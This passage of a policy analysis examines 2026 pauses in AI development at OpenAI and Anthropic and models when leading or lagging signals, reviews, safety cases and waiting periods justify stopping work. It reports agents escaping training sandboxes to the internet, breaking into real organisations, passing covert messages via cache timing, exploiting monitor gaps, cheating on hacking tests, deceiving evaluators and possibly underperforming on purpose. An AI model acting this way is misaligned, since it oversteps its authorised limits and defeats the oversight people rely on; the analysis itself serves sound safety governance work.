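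So OpenAI obeyed a leading indicator that it could have disputed, even though this held up some of its work. Two things limit what this shows. First, the hold was narrow, since Astra training and evaluations that met the new requirements continued, and OpenAI wrote those requirements. Second, the finding came 19 days after the Hugging Face alert, when OpenAI had already stopped or slowed much of its research. In the same week as the Astra announcement, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". It's hard to know whether OpenAI would have followed its rule as readily if its research had been running normally.

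The two-week training pause is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the breach and the Astra finding as reasons. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* said that the pause followed the breach and served to harden the training infrastructure.

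The breach seems to explain more of the pause, which covered some frontier training besides Astra's even though OpenAI had announced no Critical finding for any other model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also described the general policy as a matter of judgement. In a post that the technology site tbreak quotes, he said OpenAI had always promised to act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety work.

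OpenAI kept the largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, by which time it had put new safety and security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September.

### The September escape

After the breach, OpenAI cut frontier models off from the live internet during training and gave them a stored copy of the web to practise on. On 20 September a model got out by exploiting a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI paused frontier training, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

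The September incident was very similar to the one on 26 May, when an agent also found a way from a closed environment to the internet. In May a team noticed, but the runs continued, and OpenAI didn't begin stopping them for another 54 days. In September, by its own account, it stopped work the same day. The signal was of the same kind both times, but by September OpenAI had more monitoring, clearer rules about who could stop a run, and a recent scandal behind it. Companies can evidently respond much faster without finding a better indicator.

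The 30-minute rule, which OpenAI had published in August, covers the activity that raises an alert. OpenAI used its own judgement when it went well beyond the rule and stopped its other frontier training too.

Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment. They escaped from virtual machines and reached the live internet through flaws in software and settings. They also found a way to pass messages between isolated tasks by changing data in a processor's memory cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed what they found before restarting training. It said the agents had found no easy way to get online without its monitors noticing.

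That is a fairly modest standard, since it allows routes that are difficult to exploit and easy ones that the monitors should notice. The monitors may also have gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

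OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra during the same pause. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had done very well on this point. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Within a month of publishing that result, OpenAI had a successor that it did not trust enough to release. Developers therefore can't assume that an alignment result for one model will hold for the next, even in the same family.

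When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it had described an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use, but it published no pass mark for release. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the delay was a good decision. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, she said that without a settled science of safe development, companies are "kind of improvising as they go" and each weighs the evidence a little differently. OpenAI still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as its example of a model held back on 18 November.

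### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. A week later, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The first breach was in April, 12 to 16 weeks before the halt. Anthropic also paused riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

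Anthropic had leading evidence in April too. It was withholding Mythos because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. According to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. But Anthropic's knowledge that its models were dangerously good at hacking affected who it let use them more than how it tested them. A capability trigger that applies only to release would leave the same gap in testing.

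Anthropic's delay of its next base model is the clearest case of a pause without an incident. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, by at least six weeks, to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said the delay was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and was moving over 100 more employees to safety and security work. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, though smaller research projects continue.

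Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company delayed full internal use of another model to test it further and strengthen monitoring.

The pretraining delay only loosely fits the description of a response to a leading indicator, because Anthropic hasn't named an indicator or a threshold. It raised its standards and then found it did not meet them. Outsiders can't tell how many unfixed security issues would be too many, or what result in January would count as satisfactory.

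If Amodei is right, no incident at Anthropic caused the delay, but the Hugging Face breach, an incident at its main competitor, helped to change his mind about the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the breach had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He urged every frontier company to act as if the breach had happened to it.

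His first reason now has some outside support. According to Tech Trenches, METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. It published the estimate on 5 November, after Anthropic had told investors about the delay, so the publication can't have triggered the delay.

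### Rules, speed and breadth

| Pause | From signal to pause | Published rule? | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Not disclosed | None for cyber ability | A safer version of the model |
| Long-horizon model | Not disclosed | None known | New tests, monitoring and user controls |
| Hugging Face response | 54 days from the first forbidden internet access, 8 from the break-in | None known | A review of each type of work |
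| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | 12 to 16 weeks from the earliest breach | None known | Not disclosed |
| Astra hold | Same day as the finding | Yes | Stricter security for each type of work |
| Two-week training pause | Not disclosed | In part, for Astra | Hardened systems and wider monitoring |
| September pause | Same day | In part, for the affected run | Attempts to break out, then repairs |
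| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not disclosed | In part, with no known pass mark for release | Still on hold on 18 November |
| Anthropic's next base model | No dated signal | None known | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress |

One pause fully followed a published rule, three partly followed one, and five seem to have rested on judgement alone. OpenAI already had an incident response plan in July, but the plan was a weak trigger because it was vague about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve its restart. OpenAI has since had to clarify those points.

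OpenAI acted on its Astra finding the same day it reached it, but nobody knows when Astra first became capable enough. That may have been weeks before the tests, so the same-day response doesn't show that leading signals brought faster action. Delays after incidents look bad partly because incidents leave dated records that make the delays visible. OpenAI's response to the break-in was also quick when measured from the moment staff understood what had happened.

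After its two incidents, OpenAI stopped work across many models at once, while each pause that followed a leading signal affected a single model, release or training run. But the pauses that followed leading signals tended to last longer. Anthropic held Mythos for about four months and will have delayed pretraining for at least six weeks. OpenAI had held GPT-6.1 Astra for at least seven weeks by 18 November, whereas the September pause lasted 11 days.

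A likely explanation is that an incident exposes particular faults, such as a wrong DNS setting. At first the company doesn't know where else the fault exists, so it stops everything, repairs what it finds and starts again. A model's dangerous ability and its tendency to exceed its instructions don't go away in two weeks. Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI began releasing it 27 days after the hold started.

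A longer pause does not necessarily slow AI development more. Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks puts off dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Stopping all frontier training for 11 days may well have slowed OpenAI more.

### Whether outsiders can check a pause

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic's documents are the only source for the plan and the delay, and Anthropic decides when the safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches also finds the timing suspicious. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. The share price rose about 7% that morning, though Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless.

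The objection is strong on dates but weaker on whether there was a delay at all. In its share prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that something was delayed. Anthropic also listed the delay among the risks to its business, which suggests that it wasn't boasting.

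OpenAI's pauses have the same weakness. Its posts give no start or end date for the two-week pause. It restarted frontier training on 1 October but didn't explain the restart until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so for three weeks outsiders could have believed that training was still on hold. Anthropic was little clearer in the summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic published details of the training environments it had paused.

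Incidents are easier to confirm than pauses because the victim of an incident has its own records, while nobody outside a company has comparable records of a training run that did not happen. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the slowdowns but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. Amodei proposes letting outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, and reports that Anthropic has begun doing so. Such evaluators could compare a dated training plan with records of what the chips ran, which would settle most of the argument about November and January. They would also need permission to publish their findings. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic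 redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Even if the dates were exact, nine pauses would be a small sample, and they aren't independent. Four fell between 19 July and 18 August, when the Hugging Face breach was being widely discussed, and two more came within eight days of each other in September. There were therefore perhaps five separate episodes, at two companies. With a few more cases, the pattern of broad, short pauses after incidents and narrow, long ones after warnings could easily disappear.

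The sample also contains only pauses that the companies chose to disclose. If a company ignored nine warnings and acted on the tenth, the table would show one leading signal and one pause. The late-May warning at OpenAI came to light only because a disaster followed and the company investigated. Similar warnings that led to nothing have probably gone unrecorded, and without them nobody can work out how often such signals precede harm. It is also not yet clear whether holding back GPT-6.1 Astra prevented another breach or was a false alarm.

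## Weighing false alarms against late ones, and combining triggers

People may never learn whether the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra was a false alarm, because no disaster happens whether the pause prevented one or was unnecessary. A company choosing a trigger therefore has to estimate the trigger's average harms and benefits before any signal appears.

Let p be the probability of a disaster if work continues after the signal, and L the loss if it happens (L no longer stands for lead time). Let C be the cost of pausing, in the same units, and r the share of the expected loss that a pause averts. A company that continues can expect to lose pL. A company that pauses can expect to lose p(1 − r)L + C. Pausing is better when

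pL > p(1 − r)L + C, which simplifies to p × r × L > C.

If the signal often appears when the model is safe, these false alarms make p low. A late signal makes r low. For example, once thieves have published a model's weights, everyone can be sure of the theft, but r is close to zero because a pause can't get the weights back. Even for an early pause, r is well below 1, since the company may restart without finding the fault, or a rival may build an equally dangerous model.

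Dividing both sides by rL shows how sure a company needs to be:

p > C / (rL).

If C is 1, L is 1,000 and r is 0.2, a 0.5% chance of disaster justifies a pause. If the signal comes so late that r is only 0.01, the chance has to exceed 10%. So a company can reasonably act on much weaker evidence when it comes early.

Limits of this kind are common in other industries. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such limits risk thresholds and consider them more principled than capability thresholds. But they recommend that AI companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and use risk thresholds to help set them, because estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable. A strict rule could also tempt companies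 to produce artificially low estimates. The inequality above has the same weakness, so it is more useful for choosing a trigger in advance than for deciding at the time whether to pause, when everyone knows which value of p would let work continue.

### What a pause costs

Part of C is the benefit people would have had from the model. This part is largest when the pause affects release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back new frontier models in autumn 2026 until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Customers had to do without the models in the meantime. A training pause delays benefits that are further off, but it also has immediate costs. Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI's stricter security rules took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and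 delays to its frontier research.

A pause can also let rivals catch up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's November essay, quotes him as calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay used up half of it. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards.

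How much of this belongs in C depends on whose costs count. Revenue that moves from a careful company to an equally careful competitor is a loss to the company but hardly to society. If the competitor is reckless, the pause may only move the disaster elsewhere. That possibility already lowers r, so adding it to C would count it twice. A rule that binds every developer removes most of both effects, so a regulator can reasonably set a lower threshold than a company acting alone.

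A pause is also less disruptive if it leaves current products alone, so a company can trigger it on weaker evidence. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, around the time its next pretraining run would have begun. The blog gives this as a reason to be unimpressed, but it also shows how a pause can leave products alone. Planning can reduce disruption too. Alaga and Schuett relay advice that developers should decide in advance what else to run on idle chips and avoid promising release dates.

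Each false alarm also reduces the trust that makes people obey later alarms. This loss is hard to see in a single decision, but it adds up when a trigger fires often.

### An early signal and a late one

To compare the two kinds of signal, imagine a company that decides once a month whether to continue working on its most capable model. Before any signal appears, continuing has a 0.2% chance of leading to a disaster. A pause causes a loss of 1 unit. All the figures are invented.

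| | Leading signal | Lagging signal |
|---|---|---|
| Appears when the model is dangerous (hit rate) | 80% | 90% |
| Appears when the model is safe | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of disaster once it appears, p | 0.8% | 15% |
| Share of a one-off catastrophe that a pause averts, r | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The lagging signal looks better in the first three rows, but its hit rate includes all the cases in which it appears too late to help, and r accounts for them.

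The average net value of a trigger, per decision, is

(prior × hit rate × r × L) − (chance of firing × C).

For a catastrophe with L = 1,000, the leading signal averts 0.002 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 0.32 units of loss on average. It fires with probability 0.002 × 0.8 + 0.998 × 0.2, or about 0.201, so pausing causes an average loss of 0.201 units, leaving a net value of about +0.119. The lagging signal fires with probability 0.012 but averts only 0.018 units, for a net value of about +0.006. The leading signal's net value is therefore about nineteen times as large, even though it gives about 125 false alarms for every true one.

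The order reverses for a smaller harm that can happen repeatedly, such as a type of fraud. Let L be 100. The first cases are over by the time the lagging signal appears, but most of the harm is still to come, so r rises to 0.15.

| Harm | Pause on the leading signal | Pause on the lagging signal |
|---|---|---|
| One-off catastrophe, L = 1,000 | +0.119 | +0.006 |
| Repeatable harm, L = 100 | −0.169 | +0.015 |

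With these figures, pausing on the leading signal is worthwhile only if L is above about 630. For the repeatable harm, pausing on the lagging signal is worthwhile once L is above about 44. Irreversibility matters so much to the choice because a permanent harm has a large L, and waiting for proof makes r very small. Alaga and Schuett similarly think that a measure as intrusive as a pause may be appropriate only if remedies after the fact would be insufficient.

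But these figures don't include the trust lost through false alarms. The leading signal would stop work about 2.4 times a year, while a true alarm would come about once in fifty years. Few managers would keep obeying it for that long. If lost trust added 0.6 units to the harm from each false alarm, it would cancel the +0.119. Either the signal has to improve, or the first response to it has to be milder than a full pause.

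### Reviewing before the full pause

Suppose the leading signal triggers a review instead of a full pause, which reduces the loss from 1 unit to 0.1. During the review, a different team runs a second test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The company pauses development only if the second test also indicates danger.

For the catastrophe with L = 1,000, the steps are:

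- The review happens with probability 0.201 and so costs 0.020 on average.
- Both tests flag a dangerous model with probability 0.002 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.00128.
- Both flag a safe one with probability 0.998 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01996.
- Full pauses therefore happen with probability 0.021 and cost 0.021 on average.
- They avert 0.00128 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 0.256.

The net value is 0.256 − 0.021 − 0.020, or about +0.215. The company now misses 36% of dangerous models instead of 20%, but it makes only about a tenth as many full pauses, roughly one every four years. About 16 pauses are still false for every true one. If people tolerate the short reviews, each false pause could do almost 11 further units of damage to trust before the rule stopped being worthwhile.

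The calculation assumes that the review takes no time away from the response. If it does, r falls. Reviewing first is still better than pausing at once as long as r stays above about 0.125, which means that the delay could remove over a third of the benefit of acting early. If harm might happen within hours, the company should stop the activity first and do the review during the pause.

A second test adds much less if it shares the first one's faults. If it repeats the first result in half of all cases, perhaps because both teams use the same flawed scoring program, the net value drops to +0.157. If it always does so, the value is +0.099, which is worse than pausing without a review, because the company pays for a check that never changes a decision. The second team should therefore use different tasks, software and scoring, and preferably belong to a different organisation.

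Reviews also miss a dangerous model that passes the first test, for instance by doing badly on purpose, because only models flagged by that test are reviewed. The company could guard against this by giving the full review to a random sample of models that passed.

### When nobody knows the prior

The prior of 0.2% matters more than any other number in the example, and it has the least evidence to support it. The table varies the prior and keeps everything else the same, with L = 1,000.

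| Prior chance of disaster | Pause at once on the leading signal | Review first | Pause on the lagging signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | −0.168 | −0.015 | −0.008 |
| 0.05% | −0.120 | +0.024 | −0.006 |
| 0.2% | +0.119 | +0.215 | +0.006 |
| 1% | +1.394 | +1.233 | +0.071 |

Reviewing first is the best of the three rules when the prior is between about 0.03% and 0.5%. Below that range, none of the three is worth using. Above it, the company should pause at once, because the dangerous models that the second test misses do more harm than the false alarms it prevents. Two people who agree about every test result can therefore still want different rules if one puts the prior at 0.02% and the other at 1%.

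For a single decision, uncertainty about the prior is easier to handle than disagreement. The net value rises linearly with the prior, so only the average matters. A person who thinks that 0.02% and 1% are equally likely should act as if the prior were 0.51%, and at that level reviewing first and pausing at once have almost exactly the same value. Higher estimates dominate the average. A one in ten chance that the prior is 2% is enough by itself to bring the average to 0.2%.

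The first version of any trigger will therefore rest on poor estimates. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should adopt rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with products, because mature risk management could take decades to develop. He would judge companies partly by how often they revise their rules. But a company can also revise a rule to avoid obeying it. Setting the revision dates in advance would help, as would barring any change that loosens a trigger while it is firing.

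### Rules that combine the two kinds

The example suggests using both kinds of signal, with a different action for each. A leading signal should usually start a short hold. If a full pause lasts six weeks and losses build up evenly, the 0.1 units in the example cover about four days. During a hold, the company would give the model no new tools or users and would stop any run that could make it more dangerous, while a second team repeated the test. The alert threshold has to be low enough to leave time for both the original test and the repeat.

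Technical controls make short holds less disruptive. OpenAI's Control Room system stops further model output in a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual research teams don't have to build their own. In the September escape, OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If staff can stop and restart a workload this quickly, a false alarm may waste only an hour of computing.

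After an incident, the company should stop without first holding a review or weighing the costs on the day. A lagging signal raises far fewer false alarms than a leading one, about five or six for each true alarm in the example, and its value depends on a fast response because the harm is already repeating. If a delay halves r from 0.15 to 0.075, the net value for the repeatable harm falls from +0.015 to about +0.002. The stop should cover everything that relied on the failed barrier, but the company's other work can continue.

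An incident is also evidence about future models, so it should tighten the leading thresholds. Suppose a break-in by a company's agents is five times as likely if its next model is dangerous as if it is not. One break-in then raises the prior from 0.2% to about 1%. At 1%, pausing at once is better than reviewing first, as the table above shows, so the same test score that led to a four-day hold in June should lead to a full pause in August. An incident at another company with similar models should also count, but for less. Tightened thresholds should lapse after a set period of audited work without a failure. Otherwise the rules will only get stricter, and companies will look for ways around them.

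A rule also has to specify what happens if the judges disagree. Majority voting works badly when a disaster would do much more harm than a pause. Suppose two judges put the chance of disaster at 0.1% and a third puts it at 2%, while the threshold is the 0.5% derived earlier. The majority would continue, but the average of the three is 0.73%, so the company should pause unless there is a reason to trust one judge more than the others. Averaging lets one judge force a pause by naming a huge number, so the rule should require each judge to give, by a deadline, reasons that the others can check.

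If the deadline passes without agreement, the default determines whether work stops. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff must stop the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. Anthropic's draft bill for Congress instead puts the burden on the government. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an evaluator who sees a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage has to report it to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department then has to take its evidence to a federal judge, who decides whether to halt the release. Court review protects companies against arbitrary orders, which may justify the delay if the company can withdraw the model later. If the company is about to publish the model's weights, which it can't withdraw, the release should wait until the judge has ruled.

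### Safety cases as gates

Both kinds of trigger depend on someone choosing the right indicator. A gate avoids this by stopping work until the developer has shown that continuing is safe. Developers have begun to do this with safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines these as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power.

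A developer begins with a claim, for example that a model cannot cause serious harm during a certain training run. It splits the claim into smaller ones, perhaps that the model can't get out of its sandbox and that monitors would notice an attempt in time, and supports each with tests. A reviewer then looks for gaps. In its sketches of such cases, Anthropic writes that a full one could run to hundreds of pages and should ideally end in an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying the model. That limit would supply the value of p, which a developer can only estimate from triggers.

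OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes their measures for alignment, containment and monitoring, including tamper-proof records of what agents do, alerts that automatically pause a run, and thresholds that block it, for instance if a model recognises too often that it is being tested. The guidelines left out internal use and release, which OpenAI's stage-by-stage safety reviews cover. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as in aviation would be hard. By 18 November, it had introduced them. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure that the September proposals would be enough, but thought they would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI carried them out in full.

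Whether a gate is worth more than a trigger depends largely on the prior. Suppose every model has to undergo the review, with or without a signal, and each review reduces net value by 0.1. Suppose also that a thorough safety case catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. At a prior of 0.2%, the gate's net value is about +0.178, a little less than the +0.215 for a review started only by a signal. At a prior of 1%, it is about +1.69, more than any of the triggers in the table. A gate reduces net value every month, even if all the models are safe, so it makes more sense as models become more dangerous. This fits OpenAI's decision to adopt one after its agents broke into other people's systems.

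But a gate doesn't end disputes over indicators, because the sandbox claim still rests on tests and somebody has to decide how much they prove. UK AISI acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. Open problems include how to specify the main claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and how far to rely on capability evaluations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies methods from older safety-critical industries, also finds limitations in how alignment researchers have built these cases so far. A long safety case could also make a weak argument harder to spot.

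It also matters who accepts the case. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. That is more scrutiny than a research team judging its own work, but no outsider has to agree. Amodei wants the law to require risk reports, but Mowshowitz doesn't know how anyone could specify one that a determined company would find difficult to game. A reviewer with employee-like access could at least compare a report with the company's own records.

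### Waiting periods

A waiting period can begin without a danger signal. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes future models more capable, though it can still use it for alignment, security and safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. He compares the measure to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running out of control.

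The effect of the wait depends on how often new models arrive. If a company trains a better model every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of capability research for 16% of that time, and a 60-day wait for two thirds of it. With a 90-day wait, researchers would always be working with the previous generation. They could still make progress with that model, which helps explain why Lifland expects long waits to delay full automation by only about two months.

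The wait is useful only if people learn something during it. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, so a similar failure during testing would have gone unnoticed throughout a 14-day wait and been discovered just before the end of a 60-day one. Better monitoring would shorten the delay. Two weeks may be plenty for automated tests but is probably too short for laboratory trials or for an outside team new to the company's systems.

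Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) offer a theoretical argument for limiting speed when regulators know little. They study how to regulate a technology when people learn about it both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. They find that a cap on the technology's growth rate, adjusted as people learn, gives the best worst-case guarantee across possible learning processes. It is also the only such rule that is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator has no reason to abandon it later. A regulator unsure of the prior, or of how much it would learn from a pause, could find such a cap attractive. But a fixed wait of 14 or 90 days is only a rough version of it, because the wait limits one use of a new model and doesn't limit the size of the next one.

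The exemption for safety work requires a good deal of judgment. Research into making a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful, and Anthropic currently decides which projects are exempt. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can check these decisions. Someone also has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier", and a company could avoid the wait by releasing its gains in steps too small to count. An evaluator could address this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait, so that small gains add up.

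Amodei's proposal would let a qualified agency extend the wait, which again raises the question of when it should. Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would control it. This objection would be weaker if the agency had to name the unfinished test or unexplained result behind each extension, and if a company could appeal.

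Others think slowing down is the wrong aim. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Under the decision rule, a permanent ban makes sense to someone who believes r is close to zero for any temporary pause because people won't find a way to control such systems in the time gained. Amodei thinks people can build AI safely, so for him the time gained is worth a lot.

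### What should end a pause

The evidence that ends a pause should answer whatever started it, and a good rule names that evidence at the outset.

| What stopped the work | Evidence for resuming | Evidence that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on a leading signal | An independent test finds the model below the threshold, or safeguards built for the higher level withstand attack | A better score on the original test after the company has trained the model against it |
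| Stop after an incident | The company can reproduce the failure, explain it and show that the repair prevents it, there and wherever else the same fault exists | The affected system works again |
| Gate | A reviewer with no stake in the result accepts the safety case and the answers to its main objections | The company has finished the document |
| Waiting period | Evaluators have completed a list of tests fixed in advance and nothing in the results remains unexplained | The date has passed |

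Replaying an incident is a good way to test a repair. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, its new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, Business Today reports. But a replay shows only that the monitoring would catch the same attack again, so the company also needs to test it with staged attacks that the monitoring team hasn't seen.

A hold triggered by a leading signal is harder to end, because the model's ability doesn't go away. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had also been more deceptive than its predecessor, Mowshowitz reports. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and build later models from it. If a later model does well on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the training may have fixed the problem, or it may have taught the model to recognize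 the tests. New tests written by people who weren't involved in the training would help show which happened.

Work can also resume in stages. If agents misbehaved in one run in a hundred before the pause, a company might allow 3,000 closely monitored runs without internet access and widen access only if no agent misbehaves. If the runs are independent, the company could then be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate had fallen below about one in a thousand. Whether that is low enough depends on how many runs the company plans to make and how much harm one failure could do.

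The second test may be inconclusive, or nobody may manage to reproduce the failure. A pause with no end date then becomes a ban, even though nobody decided to impose one. If the pause expires automatically, the company has a reason to wait rather than investigate. The rule could instead set a date on which the decision passes to someone with wider authority, such as the company's board or the federal centre that Amodei suggests could rule on pauses. Work would stay on hold until they decide.
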